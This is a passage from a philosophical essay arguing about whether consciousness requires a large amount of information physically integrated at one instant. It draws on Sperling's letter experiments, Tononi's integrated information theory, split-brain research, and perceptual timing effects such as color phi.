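*Demystifying visual awareness* proposes a richer version of the summary view, in which the visual system computes a large number of statistics across the whole field of view, whatever the scene contains. These statistics describe the image itself, such as how various filters respond to it, rather than objects the viewer has already picked out. They could preserve much more of a scene than a few averages would. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, report that people's explicit descriptions of such summaries underestimate how rich their perception of the group is. This finding may revive Block's dispute, since a critic can say that the extra richness is unconscious.

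In *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017) reject the idea that experience is poor. They think the usual experiments make it look poor by restricting what people can say about it. Someone who can only press one of two buttons conveys at most 1 bit per answer, however much they saw. *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, an online discussion of the paper, suggests studying how people naturally describe their experience, or asking skilled artists to draw it.

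This criticism of two-button experiments is fair, but it doesn't apply to Sperling's experiment, where subjects could write down any letters and still got only about four right. Drawings are also imperfect evidence, because a detailed one takes minutes, and an artist who keeps looking back at the scene will combine many glances. Even an artist who looks only once may fill in some lines from general knowledge of what streets look like. To show that one moment contained all that detail, researchers would need to combine a brief exposure like Sperling's with a much freer kind of report.

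### Ten bits a second

People in this debate sometimes cite a much lower number. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behavior proceeds at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each character carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. Other skilled activities give similar figures, while the senses gather about a billion bits per second.

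Sperling's subjects took about 19 bits from a single flash that lasted a twentieth of a second, though they needed longer than that to write them down. The rate of 10 bits per second therefore doesn't show that experience contains equally little information. If a conscious moment lasts a tenth or a fifth of a second, that rate would leave it with only 1 or 2 bits.

A rate of output measures how quickly people choose between actions, and they can act on only a little of the information available to them. When a tone in Sperling's experiment signalled which row to report, people wrote down about 13 bits, although about 40 were available. A person lying still with their eyes open has an output close to zero but may be having a very detailed experience. The rate of output limits how quickly we could learn about someone's experience from what they do, which is one reason people have disagreed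 for so long about how rich experience is.

The billion bits the senses take in don't measure experience either. Tononi notes that nerve cells in the retina behave much like light sensors that pass signals on, and that their activity does not seem to be directly associated with conscious experience. The amount of information in a moment of experience could be anywhere in the huge range between what the senses take in and what a person's actions express.

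### The blank screen

The discussion so far has been about how much detail an experience contains, and a blank screen contains very little. Tononi instead counts the alternatives to an experience. By his count, seeing a blank screen carries an enormous amount of information, because the person could have seen any frame of any film instead. The photodiode in his thought experiment gets only 1 bit from the same screen.

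Tononi says that this kind of information "has nothing to do with how complicated the scene is". In his theory, a pure sensation of blue and the experience of a busy city street are each a single point in the same space of possible experiences.

Sperling's letters show how the two measures can agree in one case and differ in another. Imagine a person whose only possible experiences are a blank card and the 26<sup>12</sup> (about 95 quadrillion) possible grids of twelve letters, all equally likely. Seeing any one grid rules out every other experience and carries about 56 bits, the same number needed to spell out its letters. Seeing the blank card rules out just as many alternatives, so it also carries about 56 bits, although it has no letters to spell out. A device that could register only "letters" or "blank" would get 1 bit from the same card.

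According to Tononi, the alternatives matter physically because they depend on parts of the brain that are inactive at the time. Suppose someone sees a blue screen, and we remove the nerve cells that would have helped them see red. Tononi predicts that the blue would become a less specific color, even though those cells weren't doing anything. If we also removed the cells for shapes, sounds and thoughts, the person would eventually distinguish blue from other colors only the way a photodiode distinguishes light from dark.

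Introspection can't support the claim that every human experience contains a large amount of information by this measure, although it seems to support the claim that experience is detailed. People can inspect their current experience, but it doesn't include the experiences they might have had instead. Tononi argues from thought experiments about what would happen if the screen showed something else, and says that people usually don't think about the alternatives.

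The measure also fits awkwardly with the words "at once". When a person looks at a blank screen, their brain need not be processing any of the film frames that could have appeared there. It only has to be able to respond differently to each. Tononi concludes that a brain in which no nerve cell was active, but every cell was ready to respond, would be conscious, perhaps of nothing going on. He also concludes that a brain would be unconscious if someone made every cell in it fire exactly as yours are firing now but blocked the connections between them. The inactive brain would have a great deal of information in Tononi's sense, even though almost nothing would be happening in it at any moment.

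An argument for the simultaneity requirement therefore can't switch freely between the two measures. The claim that many things must be physically present together is appealing because an experience contains many details, such as the street, the noise and the cold glass. If "a large amount" instead refers to the number of alternatives, the physical system needs many possible states, but it occupies only one of them at a time.

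### How large is "large"?

On the measure of detail, the lowest plausible figure for Sperling's display is about 19 bits, and all twelve letters contain about 56. Ordinary scenes probably contain more, but there is no agreed way to count it. These figures are high enough to support some of the arguments for the requirement. Gómez-Emilsson objected that one update in the Game of Life uses only nine bits, far fewer than an experience contains. Two random letters contain more than nine bits, so the comparison holds even if experience is quite sparse. But requiring a few dozen bits wouldn't rule out many systems, since an ordinary processor can combine two 64-bit numbers in a single operation, which is more information than all the letters in Sperling's display contain.

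Supporters could set the threshold higher, but they would then have to explain why simple experiences don't count. Tononi imagines a "pure" perception of blue without other sensations or thoughts, and suggests that some meditators may come close to it. A faint tone in a dark, quiet room might be another example. A supporter could reply that even a plain blue field extends in every direction, so it contains many places that all look blue. That is a reasonable description of the experience, but repeating one color across a field adds very little information, just as a page of identical letters can be fully described by one letter and an instruction to repeat it.

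No one seems to have defended a specific minimum. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson give an example of a unified experience, two words containing 31 bits, but they don't argue that anything with fewer bits would be unconscious. *AI and Consciousness* lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might consider essential to consciousness. They include unity and the potential for flexible integration with other thoughts and experiences, but no particular amount of information. Tononi treats consciousness as a matter of degree and expects it to exist to some extent in most natural systems. On his theory, a system that integrated only a little information would have a little experience, whereas the simultaneity requirement implies it would have none.

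## Can introspection tell us what every conscious being must be like?

The simultaneity requirement covers every possible conscious being, including animals and machines nothing like us. Introspection gives each of us evidence about one human mind, and only while we are awake and paying attention. It is good evidence that people sometimes experience more than one thing together, but it can't show that every conscious being must. It also can't show whether the parts of a brain work at the same moment, because a machine that copied the brain's activity one step at a time would describe its experience in the same words.

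### From one mind to all minds

In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a feature essential if the laws of nature guarantee that it is present whenever consciousness is. He thinks unity might be such a feature but gives three reasons why introspection can't settle whether it is.

People who study their own experience carefully disagree about what they find. Some report many kinds of experience at every moment, such as the feeling of their feet in their shoes, the hum of distant traffic and a lingering irritability. Others find only the one or few things they are attending to. Some psychologists of the late 19th and early 20th centuries reported that we see nearly every object double, and that most people overlook it. Schwitzgebel finds the double-vision claim extremely hard to accept, but most of his graduate students came to agree with it after reading the literature.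 If these claims are about human experience in general, they conflict, and some careful observers must be wrong.

This disagreement weakens the claim that experience is rich more than the claim that it is unified, because people who find a great deal in each moment and people who find very little may both find that its contents belong together. Both may also be right about themselves. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt argues that people have radically different inner lives. If he is right, that wouldn't support the simultaneity requirement, since people with sparse experience would still be conscious.

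Schwitzgebel's next reason is that we can examine only the experiences that we can introspect or remember, and these may be unrepresentative. Similarly, someone who surveyed only the regulars at a masonic lodge might conclude that everyone is a freemason. Schwitzgebel shares Bayne's worry that introspection might create the unity we find, and adds that people may have disunified experiences and quickly forget them. Interrupting people at random moments to ask about their experience would not solve this problem, because they would still need to remember it long enough to answer.

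In principle, it is easier to show that a feature of consciousness is not essential than to show that it is, since one counterexample would be enough. For example, a single disunified experience would show that consciousness does not require unity. But people are bad at judging the structure of their own experience, so we would also have reason to doubt a report of such an experience.

Schwitzgebel thinks the most serious problem is that humans are a narrow sample. Even if all human experience were unified, lizards or garden snails might have disunified experiences, and a conscious machine's might be more disunified than any animal's. Bayne generalized from one person to others on the grounds that human minds share deep and stable features. That reasoning is weaker for minds less like ours, which are the ones we most need a general principle for.

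### Is unity part of the concept?

A supporter could argue that unity is part of what "consciousness" means, as having four sides is part of what "rectangle" means. Every conscious being would then be unified by definition, so the supporter would not need to generalize from humans.

Schwitzgebel examines the concept of consciousness and doesn't find unity in it. We learn what consciousness is from examples, such as a pain or a tune hummed silently. "Consciousness-with-unity" may fit all these examples, but so does "consciousness within a billion kilometers of the Earth's surface", and nobody thinks that location is part of the meaning. He admits this argument is hardly conclusive, since concepts can have implications that are easy to miss. For example, a person can understand what a rectangle is without realizing that its angles add up to 360 degrees.

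Disunified experiences are very hard to imagine, but Schwitzgebel doesn't think this tells us much about whether they are possible. A ten-year-old may be unable to imagine a number that isn't on the number line until someone introduces the square root of −1. If imagining a number means picturing that many beans, even −3 is unimaginable. Likewise, people who try to imagine a disunified experience may be picturing it from the inside as a single scene, which would fail whether or not such experiences were possible.

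Percy and Gómez-Emilsson are sympathetic to an argument that supporters of integrated information theory sometimes use. According to this argument, if we try to conceive of an experience that isn't unified, we end up conceiving of two or more unified experiences. Even an experience that feels fragmented counts as unified, because a person must have the fragments in mind together to notice that they don't fit.

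But this argument proves very little about the simultaneity requirement, because it rests on a choice about how to count experiences. That choice guarantees that each experience counts as one, but a subject might have several at a time, and each might contain almost nothing. If a creature had a hundred separate experiences at once, each of a single speck of light, every experience would be perfectly unified, but none would contain a large amount of information.

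### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. If consciousness depends on integrated information, we might expect cutting this connection to divide it.

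The classic experiments seemed to show that. When experimenters showed patients an object on the left, the patients said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the object with their left hand. In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues describe a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why. In another experiment, Joe saw a digit on his left and guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number, until he said the right digit. This looks like two minds cooperating, although de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

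Other evidence suggests that the mind stays unified. Patients say they feel unchanged after the operation, and they behave normally around other people. They can judge whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Every patient tested so far can detect and locate a spot of light anywhere in the visual field. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers on both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence is too weak to show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

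In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) tested how patients' confidence relates to how well they perform. They showed a patient known as DDC two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked him whether the shapes were the same and how sure he was. DDC did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, but could only guess when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the trials with a shape on each side, which he said were much easier, compared with 21% of the others.

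DDC apparently felt that he was seeing one complete scene, although he couldn't compare its two halves. His confidence is a reason not to treat a feeling of unity as a sign that the brain has integrated the information. Pinto and colleagues think that he has one conscious mind and that the surgery divided only his automatic, unconscious processing. But DDC gave his same-or-different answers aloud, so his confidence might have been based only on information available to the hemisphere that controls speech.

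In a second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle on one side. After a pause, a question mark appeared on the same side or the other, and he had to name the shape. He was right 68.7% of the time when the question mark was on the other side and 58.7% when it was on the same side, both better than chance. Pinto and colleagues conclude that information can still cross between the hemispheres when he deliberately works on it.

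Critics suspect that patients pass information between the hemispheres by cross-cueing, or making small eye or face movements that the other hemisphere can pick up. Pinto and colleagues reply that such cues probably carry no more than 1 bit, too little to explain most of their earlier results. But 1 bit is enough to choose between a square and a circle, so cross-cueing could still explain the result of this experiment. Pinto and colleagues also say that the patients would be aware of such a strategy and have never mentioned using one.

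New patients have since shown the classic pattern. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three people after surgeons had completely cut their corpus callosum. One of them, TJ, had to show where an experimenter had touched her fingers. She was right all 26 times when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 when she had to indicate the matching spot on the other hand. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she said she felt nothing there.

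A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimeter of fibers at the back of the corpus callosum. He got 10 out of 10 in both versions of the touch test and showed no sign of a split on any other task. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports brain imaging of new patients that also indicates a small remnant can be enough. A thin connection can therefore support a lot of integration, at least in a brain that has had years to reorganize.

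Bekir and colleagues see no evidence in their patients of the unified control of action that Pinto's group reported. But some of their tests had only a few trials, and one of the three patients with a complete cut could use colored blocks to copy patterns equally well with either hand. Those three patients were tested 6 to 34 months after their operations. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients may gradually learn to use their remaining connections, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

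A clearer test might be to ask a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something different for each. Researchers would then use a brain scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If two independent minds each chose at random, they would agree about a quarter of the time.

These tests measure what patients can compare, report and choose, which may differ from what they experience together. *How to Live in the Moment* reports the philosopher Walter Veit's argument that split-brain cases show consciousness does not require unity. It notes that researchers still dispute whether the cases show disunity of phenomenal consciousness or only of access.

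If split-brain patients had two separate minds, the simultaneity requirement could still hold, since each hemisphere might integrate plenty of information by itself. The requirement would be harder to defend if patients had a single experience that spanned both hemispheres, even though the two could exchange very little information. Recurrent processing theory, which does not tie consciousness to attention or report, allows for this. According to de Haan and colleagues, the theory implies that a mind can be unified without integrating its information.

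### Partial unity

A split-brain patient might also have something between one unified consciousness and two. For example, a patient with a headache who sees a cup on the left and a spoon on the right might experience each object together with the headache, but never the two objects together. Hurley discussed this pattern, and Bayne and Chalmers suspected it was impossible. De Haan and colleagues consider a version in which a patient has two conscious agents that share only some experiences. They also mention philosophers who have suggested that a split brain may not contain a whole number of conscious agents.

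It would be very hard to tell partial unity from two complete streams of consciousness that each contain their own headache. In either case, a person could report having a headache and seeing a cup, or having a headache and seeing a spoon. The person couldn't discover partial unity by introspection, because noticing that the cup and the spoon were not together would require having both in mind at once. Partial unity could therefore be common without anyone noticing.

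Schwitzgebel mentions the Hogan twins as a possible real case. They are joined at the head, their brains overlap, and each can report at least some of what goes on in the other's mind. He also suggests that an octopus's cognition may be only partly unified, and that its consciousness might then be too. Birds have no structure that works like the corpus callosum, so some researchers have compared them to split-brain patients, although *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* calls that comparison overstated.

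A confirmed case of partial unity would refute the thesis that a subject's experiences at any one time are always unified. The simultaneity requirement could still hold, because the cup-with-headache experience might itself contain a lot of integrated information. None of these cases clearly involves a conscious being with little integrated information at any one time.

### A copy that works one step at a time

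Even if we trusted what people report about their experience, we couldn't use those reports to find out whether the physical activity behind them was simultaneous.

Suppose a computer emulates the brain of the person at the window, doing one small calculation at a time. It works out what the first neuron will do next and stores the answer, then does the same for the second neuron, starting from the same earlier state of the brain. When it has worked through every neuron, it moves the whole simulated brain forward by a fraction of a millisecond and starts again. If the emulation is accurate, it will send the same commands to its simulated mouth as the original brain sends to the real one. So when asked what standing at the window is like, it will say that the street, the traffic noise and the cold glass are all there at once.

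The speaker's report should change the odds that their hardware works on everything simultaneously, rather than one step at a time, only if the report is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. The emulation and the person are equally likely to give the report, so the odds stay the same. We learned from studying brains, not from introspection, that many neurons in a human brain are active at the same time.

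The argument assumes that a computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects speech. Someone can reject it if they think the brain depends on physical processes that no computer could reproduce. The brain's electromagnetic field, which also affects neurons, is not grounds for rejecting it, because an emulation could calculate the field's effects too. The argument also leaves open whether the emulation is conscious, since it might say that it has a unified experience and have no experience at all.

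### Is the experience itself the evidence?

Many people will object that their evidence about their experience is the experience itself, not their reports of it, and that the emulation may give the right reports without having any experience.

In *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) quotes a version of this reply from Chalmers. Chalmers imagines a zombie twin, an exact physical copy of him that has no experiences, and accepts that it would also say "I am conscious", for the same physical reasons. But he suggests that an experience can be part of the belief about it. His belief that he is having a red experience would then partly consist of that experience, so that "there is no causal distance between the experience and the belief", while the twin's belief would contain no experience.

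If Chalmers is right, the person at the window may have evidence that the emulation lacks. But that evidence supports only the belief that the street, the noise and the cold are together in experience, and the person can't learn from it when different neurons fired. The reply therefore helps with the first three premises of the argument for the requirement but doesn't support the bridging principle.

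Tomasik asks how the knowledge that we are conscious gets into our physical brains. Our brains produce sentences about consciousness, so something must have arranged our neurons in a way that produces them. Epiphenomenalism holds that physical processes cause consciousness but consciousness has no physical effects. If so, our neurons would produce the same sentences without consciousness, and Chalmers concedes that the match between consciousness and our reports then seems to be "something of a lucky coincidence." Tomasik thinks functionalism has the simplest answer, which is that the brain's process of perceiving itself as conscious is the experience of being conscious.

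If simultaneous processing makes no difference to what neurons do, people would believe just as firmly that consciousness has a simultaneous physical basis even if it didn't. If it does make a difference, an emulation that calculated the difference one step at a time would also end up with the belief. A supporter can answer that we infer simultaneity from the character of experience rather than detecting it in our own brains, but this inference depends on the bridging principle.

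Tomasik's case for functionalism relies on Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations. He admits that applying this rule to untestable metaphysical claims is something of a leap of faith.

Illusionists reject Chalmers's reply because they hold that phenomenal consciousness, as people usually think of it, doesn't exist, and that introspection only makes it seem to. On their view, our conviction that we know our experience directly is another judgment the brain produces, and the emulation would share it. The usual objection is that seeming to be in pain is being in pain, so experience can't be an illusion. Illusionists answer that "seeming" means only being disposed to make certain judgments, and that a system can have that disposition without any experience in the disputed sense. Tomasik thinks disputes like this one come down to conflicting intuitions.

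Another possibility, which Percy and Gómez-Emilsson consider, is that experience is real but less complex than it seems. Our eyes move constantly and may take in only a small, simple part of a scene at a time. The whole scene might then seem present because we find detail wherever we look. If a moment of experience contained little enough, a single basic physical unit might carry all of it, and nothing would need to be bound together. But they note that most neuroscientists think conscious experience reflects information in many parts of the brain, and that physicists generally expect the basic units of nature to be simple.

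This limited illusionism threatens the argument for the requirement more directly than full illusionism does, because people can hold it while still taking their own experiences seriously. Someone who feels certain of being conscious may be much less certain of experiencing a hundred things at once.

### Two words are enough for something

The best defense of the introspective premise is Percy and Gómez-Emilsson's example of a reader who has experienced two words together. It works because it requires only that the reader experienced those two words together. Something must explain how that happened, whether or not the rest of the reader's experience is unified.

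Most of the objections don't undermine this modest claim. People who disagree about whether experience is crowded or sparse can mostly agree that it sometimes contains two things. In response to the worry that introspection creates unity, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out that even if consciousness is unified only when we attend to it, we still need to explain the unity that occurs then. The narrow human sample doesn't matter either, because the claim is only about humans.

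A skeptic could say that the reader experienced one word and then the other, and wrongly remembered experiencing them together. Sperling's cards make this harder to believe, because a flash of 50 milliseconds is too short for the eyes to move from one letter to another, though a person's attention could still move between the letters afterward, while the visual image was fading. An illusionist would reject the example altogether. Everyone else can reasonably believe that phenomenal binding sometimes happens in humans, and a theory that gave each neuron only its own separate experience would have trouble explaining it.

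The example falls well short of establishing the full requirement. It would work equally well with two colored dots, which carry far fewer bits than two words, so it gives no reason to think an experience must contain a large amount of information. It also can't show that binding is necessary. Some people can hold two words in mind at once, but it doesn't follow that a snail with a single faint sensation has no experience.

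## Must a simultaneous experience have a simultaneous physical basis?

Even if a reader experiences two words together, it does not follow that something in the reader's brain brought them together at the same moment. That conclusion needs a bridging principle that links experiences to their physical bases. A strong version holds that an experience and its physical basis must have the same timing. It has little support, and experiments on the timing of perception make it hard to maintain. A weaker version, that contents experienced together must have connected physical bases, is much more plausible, but those bases can be connected without all being present at one instant.

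### A mill, a verse and twelve men

In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that can think and feel, enlarged until we could walk into it like a mill. Inside we would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing to explain a perception. For Leibniz, a perception represents many things in something that is one. He concludes that only a simple substance, a thing without parts, can have perceptions.

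At most, Leibniz's mill argument shows that we can't explain experience by inspecting the parts of a machine. It doesn't show that the parts fail to produce experience. It also has nothing to do with timing, because the wheels of a mill all turn at once, and the argument, if it worked, would apply equally to any machine whose parts acted simultaneously.

Immanuel Kant examined a related argument in the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). According to the argument, if different beings each thought one word of a verse, none of them would think the whole verse, so a thought can't belong to anything made of parts and the soul must be simple. Kant called this the "Achilles" of such arguments, meaning the strongest, but he thought it failed. The concept of a thought doesn't rule out that its unity might come from many substances acting together, just as the motion of a body is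 the combined motion of its parts. Kant accepted that we represent ourselves as a single "I" without parts, but he didn't think this was evidence that the self has no parts.

He did think that a complex thought places some demands on the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he considers how we think of a line, or of the time from one noon to the next. We go through the parts in order, and if we lost each part on reaching the next, we would never have a thought of the whole. Something must therefore preserve or reproduce the earlier parts, though they need not all have arrived together.

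William James gave the most famous example in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence and think of that word as hard as they can. However closely the men stand together, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". James was attacking the theory that complex experiences are simple bits of "mind-stuff" added together.

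The twelve men are all thinking at the same time, so the example shows that simultaneity isn't enough for unity, not that it's necessary. The men also have no contact with one another. If each man whispered what he had heard, plus his own word, to the next, the last man could think the whole sentence even though the men had taken turns.

James held that the thought of a whole sentence is a single new state that corresponds to the activity of the entire brain. But he saw a difficulty with this, since "the entire brain" is only our name for a vast number of molecules. Gómez-Emilsson raises the same worry by comparing interacting parts to meshed gears.

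### Dated letters

The usual objection to the bridging principle is that a representation need not have the properties it represents. For example, the word "green" can be printed in black ink. In 1992, Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne applied this point to time, using an example from the age of sail.

In January 1815, British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans because they did not know that their governments had already signed a peace treaty in Belgium. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine how the news might have reached a British commander in Calcutta. Negotiators sign the treaty on day 1, and the battle takes place on day 15. News of the battle reaches Calcutta on day 35, but news of the treaty arrives by a slower route on day 40. The commander still knows that the treaty came first, because the letters are dated. The time a letter arrives is the time of representing,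 and the date written on it is the time represented.

The brain faces a similar problem when something touches a person's toe and forehead at once, since the signal from the toe has much farther to travel. The brain could delay every signal from the forehead long enough for any signal from the toe to arrive. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this would be bad design, because it would hold up urgent signals for a comparison the brain rarely needs. They also don't think neurons attach a time stamp to each signal. They suggest that the brain finds the best fit between the contents of different signals, as a film editor slides a soundtrack back and forth until it matches the pictures. On this view, the brain can process events out of order and still represent them in the right order, just as the editor can work on the third scene before the second.

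The philosopher Hugh Mellor agreed that a perception of a shape need not have that shape, but he thought time was an exception. He argued that to see one event precede another, a person must see the earlier event first, and that this first perception must affect the second.

Dennett and Kinsbourne accept part of this. When a spot on a cinema screen jumps from left to right, some circuit in the visual system has to register which position came first, or it couldn't distinguish this from a jump to the left. After that, it can send the message "moving right" to the rest of the brain whenever that is useful. As evidence, they cite experiments by Robert Efron in which people told apart pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in the order of their two components, even at intervals far too short for them to say which component had come first. Their brains had evidently used the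 order without making it available for report.

Some evidence favors a closer match between processing and experience. In 1997, Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people moving squares that changed color and reversed direction. When both changes happened at the same time, people tended to perceive the color change about 80 milliseconds earlier. A natural explanation is that the brain processes color faster and people perceive features in the order it finishes processing them. However, later results have been mixed, and researchers have proposed other explanations.

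### The spot that changes color too early

If a screen shows a spot in one place and then another spot nearby, people often see a single spot moving between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman wondered what people would see if the spots had different colors, and Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau ran the experiment in 1976. The two-color effect is now called color phi.

*The Logic of Appearance* describes a version in which each spot appears for about 150 milliseconds, with a gap of about 50 milliseconds. The sequence runs as follows:

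- **0 milliseconds:** a red spot appears.
- **150 milliseconds:** the red spot disappears, leaving the screen blank.
- **200 milliseconds:** a green spot appears in a different place.

People report that the red spot moves toward the second position and abruptly turns green about halfway there. Kolers and von Grünau asked them to mark where the spot changed color with a pointer as soon as they could. In *Color updating on the apparent motion path*, Chong, Hong and Shim (2014) report the same abrupt change with blue and yellow. But Bach, whose page *Colour Phi Phenomenon* demonstrates the effect, writes that he is quite uncertain what he sees.

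The reported order is strange because the spot seems to turn green before it reaches the place where the green light appears. The brain can't have produced the green part of the apparent motion until that light had reached the eye. Dennett and Kinsbourne consider two ways the experience could arise.

One explanation for the apparent motion is that the brain holds the red spot back from consciousness until it has identified the green one, then fills in the motion and presents the whole sequence. This is the "Stalinesque" explanation, named after Stalin's show trials because the person accurately remembers a staged event. The other is that the person consciously sees a still red spot and then a still green one, but the brain almost immediately replaces that memory with one of a moving spot. This is the "Orwellian" explanation, named after the officials in *1984* who rewrite history.

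Suppose we asked people to press a button as soon as they saw a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. That seems to rule out the Stalinesque account, since people would have started to respond before the green spot appeared. But a defender could say that the red spot triggered the response unconsciously. The two accounts also predict the same reports, and the person having the experience couldn't tell which was true. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no real difference between the two accounts.

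On their own Multiple Drafts model, the brain identifies colors, shapes and movements at various places and times and keeps revising the results, with no central "Cartesian Theater" where everything comes together and becomes conscious. They point out that asking whether two signals arrive simultaneously makes sense only if we say where they are going. For example, the psychologist Ernst Pöppel found that people react to sounds 30–40 milliseconds faster than to lights. Sound takes about that long to travel 10 meters, so a flash and a bang from 10 meters away should produce equally fast reactions. But that test only measures when a finger presses a button. Inside the brain, the sound might reach one area before the light and another area after it.

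Color phi refutes the simple theory that people experience events in the order in which their brains identify them, if we take their reports at face value. It is weaker evidence against the view that conscious states have the same order as the events they present. On the Stalinesque account, the person could experience red, then motion, then green, in the order they report but slightly late. On the Orwellian account, the person experienced red and then green, and later misremembered. Either way, the order of the conscious states could match the order in the experience. This reply requires a fact about exactly when each content became conscious, even if no experiment could discover it. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject such facts, but someone who doesn't think every fact must be discoverable can accept them.

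If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the simultaneity requirement has a different problem. Over intervals of up to several hundred milliseconds, there may be no answer to whether all the contents of an experience became conscious at the same instant.

### How long the brain can take

In color phi, a later event affects how people experience an earlier one. Psychologists call this postdiction. A similar effect occurs in touch. If a device taps a person's wrist five times, then taps twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50–200 milliseconds between taps, the person may feel evenly spaced taps, as if a small rabbit were hopping up the arm. People feel the second tap some distance up from the wrist, but if the five wrist taps come alone, they feel all five at the wrist. So the taps near the elbow affect where people feel earlier taps.

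Researchers have tried to measure how late an event can come and still affect what people see at an earlier moment. In 2000, David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski studied the flash-lag illusion, in which people see a moving object as farther along its path than it is when a nearby light flashes. They concluded that what people see at the time of the flash depends on what happens in roughly the next 80 milliseconds.

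In experiments published in 2019, the vision scientist Michael Herzog and his colleagues Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Adrien Doerig found much longer intervals. They showed people streams of short lines spreading outward from a center, each line made of an upper and a lower half. When the halves of one line were slightly out of alignment, people saw the other lines in the stream as misaligned too. If the experimenters misaligned two lines in opposite directions, the effects tended to cancel, and people couldn't report either one separately. This combining lasted for up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. Two lines that appeared close together did not combine if they fell in different time windows.

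Herzog, Thomas Kammer and Frank Scharnowski proposed in 2016 that the brain analyzes a scene unconsciously and almost continuously. When the analysis is complete, all its results become conscious together, which may be hundreds of milliseconds after the events. In their theory, the percept includes labels for when things happened and how long they lasted, much as the date on a letter shows when it was written, regardless of when it arrives.

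According to this theory, the contents of a percept become conscious at the same time. The evidence for the theory comes from what people report seeing, and doesn't show that the activity behind a percept all occurs at one instant. It therefore doesn't establish the simultaneity requirement. Like the retentional model, the theory allows a percept to be shorter than the event it presents.

Other work casts doubt on whether perception comes in separate frames. In a 2018 survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White found no consistent evidence for frames of any particular duration, though he didn't think researchers had decisively refuted the idea. In *Dynamic evolution of Motion Perception* (2007), Ryota Kanai and colleagues found that people noticed a brief gap in a moving display well if it came within about 200 milliseconds of the start of the motion, but less well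 from about 300 milliseconds onward. The perception of motion apparently takes time to settle, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it becomes complete at a single instant.

### Doesn't the experience itself have to exist?

Supporters of the requirement can accept the distinction between the time of representing and the time represented but deny that it answers their question. The distinction concerns what an experience is about, whereas they are asking what it takes for an experience to exist. A letter can describe a fire without being hot, but someone with a headache has more than a description of pain. If that person also hears birdsong, the pain and the sound both exist in the same experience. Whatever physical activity they depend on must also exist, and it must play some part in their being experienced together.

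Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) make a similar point about color phi in *The color phi phenomenon*. They argue that if perception is physical, some brain activity must reflect what the person perceives, however strange the perception is. Their simulations show that such activity isn't especially difficult to produce. In one, a network of four artificial neurons responds to two signals in the reverse of their order of arrival, as long as the signals arrive close together. A larger network produces an equivalent of the color phi effect without being trained to do so. They suggest that the illusion may simply be a side effect of how networks like these respond over time.

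The case for a joint physical basis is strong. A pain and a sound in two different people aren't unified, so something relevant must differ when one person has both. An illusionist might say that the only difference is in what the person is disposed to believe, but even that disposition would need a joint basis, because the belief is about both the pain and the sound.

The reply doesn't show that this basis must exist at an instant. A football match exists at half past three, even though part of it is over and part hasn't happened yet. If an experience exists in the same way, its physical basis can also be spread over time. The parts of a match belong together because they follow one another, share the same rules and players, and affect what happens next. The relation that unites an experience is presumably quite different, but it could also link events at different times.

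Presentists, who hold that only the present exists, might object that the earlier parts of a drawn-out process no longer exist when its last part happens, and so can't be part of anything. But presentists also need to explain how football matches can occur, and could probably explain drawn-out experiences in the same way. To treat experiences differently, they would need a separate reason to think that an experience must exist all at once.

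### Matching structure

Chalmers has proposed a more moderate bridging principle, which he calls structural coherence. It holds that the structure of a person's experience corresponds to the structure of their awareness, by which he means the information directly available for guiding behavior and, in beings with language, for verbal report.

Chalmers's main example is color. The colors we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, so we can arrange them in a three-dimensional space. The visual system also analyzes light along three axes, and every difference between two color experiences corresponds to a difference in processing. Chalmers thinks the same holds for the layout of the visual field and even for emotions, since a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing. He doesn't think this correspondence captures everything about experience. For example, two people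 might have the same structure of color experience although one sees red where the other sees green.

The correspondence requires relations in the brain that match the relations in the experience, but the brain doesn't need to have the same properties as the experience. An orange experience is more similar to a red one than to a blue one, and something in the brain must correspond to that relation, but no neuron has to be orange. Similarly, if a person experiences two notes as simultaneous, the processing must somehow distinguish this from hearing one note after the other. Neurons that fire at the same time could do this, but so could a label or a stored comparison.

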